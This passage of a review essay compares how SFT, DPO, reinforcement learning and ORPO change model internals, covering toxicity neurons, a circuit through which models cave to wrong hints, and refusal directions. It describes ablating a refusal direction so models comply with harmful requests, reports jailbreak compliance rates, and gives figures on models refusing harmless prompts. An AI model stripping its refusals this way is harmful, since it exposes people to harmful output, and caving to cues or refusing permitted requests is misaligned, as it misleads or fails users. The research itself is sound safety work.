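Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes small, spread-out changes because the KL penalty discourages large ones. They contrast this with earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, made concentrated changes in late layers. They did not train an SFT model to test this hypothesis, and a low learning rate could also keep every change small.

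### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain in GPT-2 medium and three newer base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465 (on a different scale from the one Lee and colleagues used). DPO itself lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons explained 24% of the drop. In the other models, they explained between 2.5% and 16.5%.

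This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which amplifying toxic neurons restored toxicity. Amplifying those neurons could make a model toxic regardless of how training had reduced its toxicity, so the result shows that the neurons still work but doesn't show that DPO acts mainly by reducing their activation.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxicity direction, and the rest moved it closer. The neurons that moved it away fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

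However, these four groups include every neuron that moved away from toxicity, so they are a way of sorting the neurons rather than four separate mechanisms. The patch can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity.

Yang and colleagues then reduced toxicity without any training by changing the activations of about 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction opposed toxicity. This worked at least as well as DPO in all four models. Small shifts across many neurons may therefore be a general way to suppress toxic text, not something specific to the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same neuron groups may appear after SFT or RLHF, but did not test this. Lee and colleagues later extended their study to Llama 2 7B, again with DPO.

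### Stronger connections after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies four pairs of published math models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consists of an SFT model and a model trained from it with GRPO (two pairs), PPO (one pair) or DPO (one pair).

They treated each network as a graph, in which an edge carries the output $O$ of one attention or MLP layer to the input $H$ of a later one. Removing an edge subtracts $O$ from $H$. To estimate how much that would raise the loss, they calculated

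$$W=-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens of its own solution. One backward pass scores every edge, whereas removing the edges one at a time would require a separate run for each. Zhang and colleagues used only problems that both models in a pair had solved, with solutions of similar length, and analyzed the first 3% to 50% of a typical solution.

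They summarized the edge scores with three measures:

- **Activation intensity** is the average of $|W|$ over all edges and solutions.
- **Information complexity** is the entropy $-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of $|W|$ values in bin $b$ of a histogram. It is high when the values are spread across many bins.
- **Distribution kurtosis** is the average fourth power of the scores' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

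Zhang and colleagues report that PPO and GRPO raise intensity and complexity and lower kurtosis. Counting the results across their three datasets and the different solution lengths gives 30 comparisons for PPO and GRPO and 11 for DPO:

| Change after training | PPO and GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Higher activation intensity | 26 of 30 | 3 of 11 |
| Higher information complexity | 24 of 30 | 6 of 11 |
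| Lower kurtosis | 27 of 30 | 11 of 11 |

PPO and GRPO often changed the intensity by 10% or more, while DPO never changed it by more than 5%. But DPO was even more consistent on kurtosis than the other two.

The 11 DPO comparisons all come from one pair of models, so they can't separate the effect of DPO from the effects of that pair's starting model, data and training length. The scores also depend on the model's confidence, because the gradient shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to its tokens. Intensity can therefore change even if the model uses the same connections in the same way.

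### Does on-policy sampling explain the difference?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to on-policy sampling. In SFT, the model imitates a fixed set of solutions, so it can rely on a few strong connections. In PPO and GRPO, the model samples many solutions itself and has to use weaker connections to handle the variety. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs, so it has less need to use these weaker connections.

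The DPO model is a poor test of this explanation because its developers used iterative DPO, which refreshes the answers between rounds and so falls somewhere between offline and on-policy training.

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school math with a variant of GRPO, once at a temperature of 0.6 and once at 1.0. At 0.6, intensity and complexity peaked higher in the middle of training, and kurtosis fell further. The model also learned more, reaching 51.2% accuracy compared with about 36.5% at 1.0.

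Both runs were on-policy, so they don't show what happens when the answers are fixed. The result also doesn't fit the explanation well. A higher temperature gives more varied solutions, which should have made the connections more diverse, but they became less diverse. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra variety was mostly noise. The three measures may instead track how much a model has learned, regardless of where its answers came from.

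A better test would be to train offline, with the same loss, on solutions saved from an on-policy run. Nikolich and colleagues' weight comparisons also need this test.

### One circuit for several biases

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving, and in *Many Biases, One Circuit* they traced it through several stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions and four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier reply attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

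Gupta and colleagues first looked for the attention heads in assistant models through which cues turned correct answers into wrong ones. For each head, they replaced its output just before the answer with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many answers became correct again. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of the best eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Different cues mostly acted through the same heads. Heads chosen using three cue types still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by the fourth. The circuit was less concentrated in Qwen2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44%.

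They then asked whether assistant training had built the circuit. In plain text, which both versions can read, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B caved on 75% of questions and the assistant version on 58%. Assistant training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models compared in plain text, which came from four families, and raised it in one. A comparison in chat format alone would have suggested that training created the behavior, because there the base Llama model never caved and the assistant caved on 48% of questions. But the base model could barely answer questions in that format, so the comparison covered few questions.

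Weight-copying experiments also suggest that SFT changed what reaches the circuit's heads more than the heads themselves. Gupta and colleagues took six of these heads in Tulu 3's SFT model and replaced their query and output weights with the base model's. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Caving went from 80% to between 81% and 82%, so SFT's effect does not depend on its changes to these weights. By contrast, copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%.

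Very little training was enough to activate the circuit in chat format. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. The model then caved on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu 3's SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads found in Llama's assistant version reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Training on 200 coding examples also raised the caving rate to about that of Tulu 3's SFT model.

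Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns to the prompt, without any training, raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69%. Patching six of the circuit's heads reversed about half of the changed answers. The base model's weights therefore already contain a working version of the circuit. Since a prompt alone can activate it, chat-style text seems to matter more than the SFT loss. DPO or reinforcement learning on similar dialogues might activate it too, but the experiments did not test this.

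### What changed between DPO and reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues also compared the last two training stages of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, which are DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue pointing to a wrong option raises that option's probability. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.009 to 0.116. Eleven of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

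These tests cover only five pairs of checkpoints from two training pipelines. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so they don't show how often new reinforcement learning runs would have the same effect.

The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where susceptibility changed by −0.001. Reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result provides little evidence about whether the effect disappears in larger models.

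To find out what had changed, Gupta and colleagues ran both checkpoints on the same prompts and, in chosen layers, replaced one checkpoint's attention patterns with the other's. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from earlier positions. Their score, $M$, is the share of the difference in susceptibility that the swap transfers, so a value of 1 means that the altered checkpoint becomes as susceptible as the other.

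"Readers" are heads that attend most often to the letter of the suggested option. "Writers" are heads that strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. The table gives $M$ for swaps in each direction, on prompts in which the user suggests an answer.

| Layers swapped | Tulu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers, just below the readers | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Layers with readers | −0.29 and −0.27 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
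| Layer with the main writer | 0.68 and 0.64 | no separate layer |
| Six middle layers and the writer layer | 0.88 and 0.89 | no separate layer |
| Random sets of six other layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

Swapping attention in the middle layers moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. These layers also affect how the base models respond to cues. When Gupta and colleagues increased the middle layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its natural level, the Llama base model's susceptibility rose from 0.05 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning appears to have adjusted an existing process.

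The evidence from the controls is weaker than the last row of the table suggests. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the middle layers transfer more than twice as much as any control set. Tulu 3 failed this test because two random sets that included the main writer's layer transferred 63% to 74%. The random sets in the table come from a second round that excluded this layer. That round used the same questions on which the researchers had noticed the layer's role, so new questions would be a stronger test.

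A similar problem arose with two other types of cue. The swap transferred 48% to 78% in the three cases with a measurable difference, but one random control in Tulu 3 reached 47%, above the preset limit of 30%. The paper lists 13 preset rules that the results did not meet. The swap is good evidence that attention in the middle of the network matters, but not that the effect is confined to the six chosen layers.

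The rest of the training recipe can matter more than the final stage. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.15 less susceptible than the final Tulu 3 model trained from the same base, a larger gap than any of the 13 stage differences.

### How models use what they already represent

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division between old and new mechanisms in how OLMo 2 follows instructions. They compared the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints on tasks that pair the same word with different instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form.

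Copying the residual stream from the last token of the instruction into a run that contained only the adjective often moved the correct answer up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. That position therefore holds a usable summary of the task, called an instruction vector. Copying the vectors from two layers together helped more than the combined gains from copying each one alone, so a method that tests one component at a time can miss part of a circuit.

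Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that, in both base and tuned models, a linear probe identified the task an instruction described with more than 98% accuracy. The tuned models relied on different combinations of layers than the base model did, but SFT and DPO models used similar ones. They conclude that base models already form instruction vectors, and that tuning trains the model to use these vectors to select a circuit for each task.

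The evidence for the second part is weaker. The paper reports that different tasks in the 1-billion-parameter models shared their most active heads in early layers but not in later ones. But its figures for this pattern compare two settings of the method used to trace the heads, not two tasks. The base model also has high overlap in the first two layers and low overlap in the last two, so the figures don't establish that tuning created the ability to select circuits.

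In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) more directly separated what a model represents from what it answers. Six base models and their tuned versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Linear probes on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Tuning made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity ($d'$) by 0.34. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations, so a general preference for answering "human" does not affect it.

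Laubrock could compare the checkpoints after each stage for two of the models, and found that the change occurred during SFT. By combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, Laubrock traced the change to weights in the early layers. Laubrock also copied activations between checkpoints. From the middle of the network onward, copying activations at the positions after the text transferred the change, but copying those at the text itself did not. SFT therefore seems to have mainly changed how the models used information about the text when they answered.

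The direction of the change depended on the task. Probes could almost perfectly identify whether statements with negations were true, but several base models answered poorly. In this case, tuning improved the answers.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers about chat messages, so that it tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. These answers matched those of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts. The added examples were enough to change how the model used its representations, so a similar difference between two models does not show that they had different objectives.

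### New circuits or adjusted ones?

Most of this evidence suggests that different objectives adjust existing circuits. DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place, 200 examples activated a circuit that the Llama base model already had, and tuning changed how models used information that they already represented. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO, SFT and DPO. It studied how well models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answer from a supplied text that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. DPO improved this most, SFT moderately and the tested versions of GRPO only a little, but the gains mostly relied on heads that were already important.

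If all three objectives mainly adjust existing circuits, a fingerprint would have to be a consistent difference in which parts they adjust or by how much. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports one such difference in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning shared more of its important heads with the starting model than the SFT model did, and it forgot less. But SFT also produced larger gains on the science questions, so it may have changed the circuit more because it taught the model more. Comparing checkpoints with equal gains would help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of learning more.

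*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) provides evidence for new circuits. In Qwen models and one Llama model, SFT and distillation steadily added attention heads to the circuits used for reasoning, while GRPO added some heads and later removed others. This could be a difference between objectives, but the number of new heads depends on the threshold for including a head in a circuit. Suppose a head counts if removing it lowers accuracy by at least 2 points. A head whose effect grows from 1.9 to 2.1 points would then appear to be new, although its role has barely changed. To show that a head is new, researchers also need to measure its effect in the starting model, on prompts that model can handle.

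The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Base models can already write polite text, follow hints and recognize an instruction, so training can adjust existing circuits. Long mathematical reasoning may require combinations of attention heads that the starting model rarely uses. Studies that look for a known circuit after training are also more likely to find adjustment than studies that search each checkpoint for circuits from scratch.

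Comparisons of successive checkpoints can show when a circuit changed, but not whether the loss caused the change. In Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, SFT comes first and introduces the chat format, so it would probably produce the largest change in any circuit that depends on that format. Reinforcement learning comes last and also changes the prompts, the source of the answers and what training rewards. The rise in susceptibility after DPO could come from any of these changes, or from more training.

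Researchers could isolate the effect of the loss by starting several runs from the same DPO checkpoint. One group would continue with reinforcement learning, saving every sampled answer. Other groups would train on those answers with SFT or DPO, using several learning rates and seeds. If susceptibility rose only under reinforcement learning, and swapping attention in the middle layers transferred the increase in each of those runs, the likely cause would be the loss or on-policy sampling. Another group, trained offline on the saved answers with the reinforcement learning loss, would separate the effect of the loss from that of on-policy sampling.

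## Does the objective change how a model refuses?

Refusal is a useful test case because nearly every assistant learns it and researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that controls it. If objectives left fingerprints in refusal, models trained with different objectives, but from the same base and on the same data, would consistently use different directions or components to refuse.

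### Finding a refusal direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, the candidate direction is the difference between the two average activations:

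$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\in\text{harmful}}h_i^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\in\text{harmless}}h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidate refusal directions, one for each pair of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on new prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

They then tested the chosen direction with two interventions. Ablation removes it from every activation, $h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Addition adds $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from. In 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablation made the models comply with harmful requests and addition made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

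Six of these models learned safety through fine-tuning and seven through preference optimization, so having a single refusal direction does not distinguish the two approaches.

One difference did coincide with the type of training. With the developer's default system prompt, the preference-optimized Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% of harmful requests after ablation, compared with 78% to 84% for the fine-tuned Qwen models. Without the system prompt, the ranges were 61% to 80% for Llama 2 and 75% to 79% for Qwen. But the two families also had different developers, training data and system prompts, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the objective.

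### Recognizing harm and refusing

Harmful and harmless requests differ both in their content and in the answer the model is about to give, so a refusal direction can mix the two. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated the two and found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later tokens. Two models could therefore recognize harm the same way but differ in how they turn that recognition into a refusal.

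Assistant training seems to change the refusal direction more than it changes the directions for related concepts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked refusal and moral content through the training of OLMo-3 7B. The moral-content directions formed during pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40°, and DPO and reinforcement learning then barely moved them. The final refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model. Cosines with unrelated directions rarely exceeded 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor at most.

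Cosines between refusal directions need to be compared with a chance baseline. At the last token before the answer, activations in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson studied varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In a space that small, unrelated directions can have a cosine of 0.4 by chance.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also found a very low cosine between the refusal direction of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and those of two assistants built from it. One was Tulu 3's SFT model and the other was Meta's Instruct model, which had preference training as well. Directions for whether a statement is true were very similar in all three models. Du and colleagues then moved refusal directions between models and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

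| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after ablation: SFT model | Instruct model | Harmless prompts refused after addition: SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99% | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 99% | 95% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | 79% | 36% | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model | not reported | 1% | not reported | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction generally does not transfer. However, adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so a direction can keep much of its effect despite low cosine similarity. The SFT model's direction also worked well in the Instruct model, where ablating it removed more refusals than in the SFT model itself. The two assistants thus shared much of their refusal mechanism, despite having different developers, data and training stages.

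Comparing directions layer by layer can also exaggerate a difference, because fine-tuning can move the layer and token position where the refusal direction appears. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example from a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. The original model's refusal direction still worked when written into the layer where the fine-tuned model's direction appeared, cutting the success of one automated attack by almost 90%.

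### The wording of refusals

The training answers can change the geometry of refusal even when the loss stays the same. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains how with a derivation for SFT. On the first token of a refusal, the loss pushes the last layer's activation toward the vector for that token. If most refusals in the data open with the same word, the pushes from different prompts are nearly parallel. Labunets proves that the stable rank of these first-token targets is

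$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If 80% begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. With five equally common openings, it is 5.

In experiments with OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the gradients and activations, and they made ablating a single direction less effective. Labunets also compared OLMo-2's checkpoints and found that their refusal directions were closely aligned from SFT onward. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore seem to have kept the direction SFT established, although they might have built a different one if they had been applied first.

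### SFT, DPO and unlearning in a toy model

In an early experiment, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared three losses from one starting point, a transformer with about three million parameters trained on an artificial language. Each instruction combined operations with a text, and the combination determined whether the instruction was unsafe. The model had to carry out safe instructions and answer unsafe ones with a "null" symbol. It learned this through either SFT, a form of DPO, or unlearning, which adds a term to the SFT loss that makes bad answers less likely.

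All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe instructions into clusters. The weight updates acted mainly on unsafe inputs and wrote to directions that the original weights barely used. DPO and unlearning moved the clusters farther apart than SFT did. They also held up better when an instruction combined a safe operation with an unsafe one. The table shows how accurately each model carried out these mixed instructions, so lower numbers mean safer behavior:

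| Method | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 51.2% |

The tenfold difference in learning rate changed DPO's result by 25 points, but the gap between SFT and DPO was larger than that at both rates, so the learning rate doesn't explain the gap. On two other adversarial tests, though, every model failed more than 92% of the time.

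The objectives may differ in the strength of their effect rather than in its mechanism. When Jain and colleagues scaled up the weight update from SFT, the SFT model became much more robust and still handled safe instructions well. They also looked for the clusters in Llama models, but they compared base models with Meta's chat versions, so those results don't show how the losses differ.

### Three methods on three base models

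The most detailed study of refusal in full-sized models is by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each of three methods, for nine trained models in all:

- SFT on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), in which the training answers also contain reasoning about whether the request is safe. GPT-4o wrote this reasoning.
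- ORPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to safety prompts.

SFT and Ra-SFT therefore share a loss and differ in their training answers, while ORPO has a different loss.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests in two adversarial test sets, WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) and StrongREJECT (420 prompts). They also measured how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which only sound dangerous. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

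| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Llama | 55.5% [53.3–57.6] | 47.8% [45.6–49.9] | 45.3% [43.0–47.4] | 21.8% [20.1–23.6] |
| Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Gemma | 59.1% [56.9–61.2] | 44.2% [41.8–46.0] | 38.6% [36.5–40.4] | 3.4% [2.6–4.2] |
| Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Qwen | 51.2% [49.1–53.4] | 35.3% [33.2–37.0] | 36.6% [34.5–38.7] | 18.8% [17.1–20.5] |
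| Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Llama | 65.5% [61.0–69.8] | 34.3% [31.2–40.5] | 6.7% [4.5–9.0] | 1.2% [0.2–2.4] |
| Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Gemma | 72.1% [67.9–76.4] | 31.0% [26.4–35.2] | 7.9% [5.5–10.5] | 0.0% [0.0–0.0] |
| Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Qwen | 33.3% [28.8–37.9] | 7.4% [5.0–10.0] | 4.3% [2.6–6.4] | 3.8% [2.1–5.7] |
| Harmless prompts refused | Llama | 6.0% [3.2–8.8] | 59.6% [54.0–65.2] | 42.8% [36.8–48.8] | 34.4% [28.8–40.0] |
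| Harmless prompts refused | Gemma | 0.4% [0.0–1.2] | 36.0% [30.4–41.6] | 0.8% [0.0–2.0] | 31.6% [25.2–37.6] |
| Harmless prompts refused | Qwen | 17.2% [12.8–22.0] | 62.4% [56.8–68.0] | 24.0% [18.4–29.6] | 32.0% [26.8–37.6] |

ORPO had the lowest compliance on WildJailbreak in all three families, by a wide margin. SFT refused the most harmless prompts in all three, although its interval overlaps ORPO's in Gemma. Ra-SFT was less consistent, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts in Gemma and 42.8% in Llama.

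### Ra-SFT has the most distinct refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction at every layer of each model. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. Every trained model's direction also differed from the base model's.

Convergence varied by layer and model family. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21. The cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly through the late layers, from 0.80 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. Convergence was weakest in Llama.

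Resampling the prompts usually gave directions with cosines above 0.9 to one another, so the gap between SFT and ORPO in Gemma is larger than the noise from prompt choice. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, resampling alone lowered the cosine to between 0.7 and 0.8, so a similar cosine between two methods there would not indicate a difference.

The largest difference in refusal directions is between models trained with the same loss on different answers. ORPO's resemblance to SFT is unsurprising, because the ORPO loss is the SFT loss plus a penalty weighted at only 0.1 in these runs. DPO and IPO have no SFT term, so their refusal directions could differ more from SFT's.

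Part of Ra-SFT's distinctness may come from where the directions were measured. In Gemma and Qwen, the Ra-SFT models open every answer with a marker that begins their reasoning. At the end of the prompt, they are about to write that marker whether the request is harmful or not, while SFT and ORPO models are about to start either a refusal or a helpful answer. If Nguyen and colleagues measured there, as Arditi and colleagues did, the directions would differ even if all the models eventually refused the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's Ra-SFT model sometimes refuses without writing the marker, and its direction was distinct too. Extracting the direction at the end of the reasoning would make the comparison fairer.

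### Which heads and MLPs matter?

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find the components that affect refusal, focusing on the five most important layers of each model. In the table, components with positive effects promote refusal and those with negative effects suppress it. Stability is the average rank correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts.

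| Model | Method | Top-ranked component | Effect | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | head 25, layer 30 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| Llama | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | +0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | spread over several MLPs | 0.63 |
| Gemma | SFT | MLP, layer 40 | between +0.24 and +0.47, like the others | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 39 | −0.44 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | between +0.24 and +0.47, like the others | 0.39 |
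| Qwen | SFT | MLP, layer 32 | positive | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | +0.48 | 0.87 |

An MLP ranks first in controlling refusal in eight of the nine models. Llama's apparent shift in control from attention heads under SFT to MLPs under Ra-SFT and ORPO depends on a single model and does not replicate. In Llama, head 25's suppressing effect weakened from −0.33 under SFT to −0.20 under Ra-SFT and −0.15 under ORPO. Harmful compliance fell in the same order, but three models would line up this way by chance one time in six.

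SFT and ORPO look alike in Gemma, where many components have similar effects, and in Qwen, where the same MLP ranks first. Nguyen and colleagues argue that Ra-SFT installs a distinct type of circuit in every family, one with uneven effects and a dominant MLP. But the dominant MLP promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen, and MLPs dominate in Qwen under every method. The evidence for a common Ra-SFT circuit is therefore weaker than the evidence for a distinct Ra-SFT direction.

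The circuits also don't explain which attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that SFT models are vulnerable to misleadingly framed requests because their refusal depends on attention heads, which respond to particular words. In Gemma, however, SFT and ORPO had the same evenly spread circuit, yet the SFT model complied with about half of these requests and the ORPO model with none. Qwen's base model was already vulnerable to disguised text. Each type of attack had only 60 prompts, too few to detect small differences. For example, Qwen's ORPO model complied with 11 of 60 prompts of one type, which is consistent with a true rate from 11% to 30%.

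### How well matched was the training?

Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but ORPO's data differed from SFT's in size and probably in content. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers looked up the 4,000 safety prompts in the original BeaverTails dataset, which gave a training set of 11,179 prompts. The other methods had 20,000, of which 16,000 were ordinary requests. If ORPO's set contained no ordinary requests, it had nearly three times as many safety examples as SFT's. This difference could explain much of ORPO's low compliance with harmful requests, even if the loss had no effect.

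The amount of training also differed. With 128 examples per step and three passes through the data, SFT took about 470 steps and ORPO about 260. Both used the same learning rate, which is more reasonable for ORPO than it would be for DPO, since most of ORPO's loss is ordinary SFT.

The confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model once, with one seed, so no one knows how much two ORPO runs would differ. Even when they evaluated the same Gemma ORPO model again under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

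Ra-SFT separates from SFT and ORPO in three model families, which passes part of the recurrence test, but all three used the same training data. The difference between SFT and ORPO has not passed the noise test or the cause test. Running SFT on only the preferred answers from ORPO's pairs, with the same number of steps and at least four seeds for each method, would address both.

### Is there a trade-off between three kinds of safety?

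Nguyen and colleagues also propose a "trilemma" among three goals: refusal that is spread over many components, steering toward safety that leaves general ability intact, and small local edits that can correct mistakes. They report that no method they tested achieved all three.

Two of these goals conflict almost by definition, because if refusal is spread evenly over many components, editing any one of them will change little. This would be true of any objective, so the conflict isn't specific to SFT or ORPO.

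The effect of steering on general ability depended more on the base model than on the method. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the refusal direction and tested them on 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions. Gemma's accuracy stayed about the same under all three methods, while Llama's fell to 4% or less. But Llama had little ability to lose, since it scored only 28.5% to 35.5% before steering and guessing among four options gives 25%.

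They also compared steering in the layers where the refusal direction was largest with steering in those where patching had the largest effect. Harmful compliance in Gemma's Ra-SFT model fell from 36.0% to 17.2% with the first choice and from 38.0% to 32.8% with the second. In Qwen's SFT model, it fell further with the first choice, from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on the knowledge questions dropped from 59% to 30%. The comparison may be unfair because, if the added vectors kept their relative lengths, the same setting gave a larger push in the layers where the direction was largest.

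The Gemma ORPO model is nearly a counterexample to the trilemma. Its refusal was widely distributed, and steering the model away from refusal cut refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%. Its accuracy on the knowledge questions stayed at 45.0%, and harmful compliance rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. However, this method edits whole layers, so it may not count as a local correction. The more local test, which edited a single attention head, was unreliable in Llama, where the SFT model repeated the question instead of answering even when the edit strength was zero.

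The objections to each method don't match the three goals either. The objection to Ra-SFT is that writing out reasoning takes more compute, and the objection to ORPO is that it refuses too many harmless requests, although SFT refused more of them. The results show that none of these nine models is ideal, but they don't establish a general trade-off.

### Refusal under DPO, PPO and IPO

No one appears to have trained full-sized models from the same base with DPO, PPO and IPO and compared what happens inside them when they refuse. The closest work on DPO is the toy experiment by Jain and colleagues, which did not include PPO or IPO.

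Other comparisons of objectives measure only behavior. *Objective Matters* (2026) matched the data and optimization and found consistent trade-offs between safety and capability across objectives. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on questions that an image cannot answer. Training increased refusals, but some responses both refused and attempted an answer. Suresh and colleagues also found a direction that increased refusal, but they extracted and tested it only in the original models. Comparing that direction across the four trained versions would have tested for fingerprints.

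Studies disagree even about how adding DPO after SFT changes refusal behavior. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse in Hausa and found that adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful one. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) found that DPO raised refusals of harmless prompts from 22% to 31% in a Llama model but lowered them from 19% to 14% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

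The base model's pretraining data may explain some of this inconsistency. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same SFT and DPO training to versions of OLMo-2 1B that differed in the last part of their pretraining data. Refusal weakened during DPO. The models also responded differently to the training, and the paper traces those differences to the pretraining data.

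## Do the objectives generalize differently, and do internal differences explain it?

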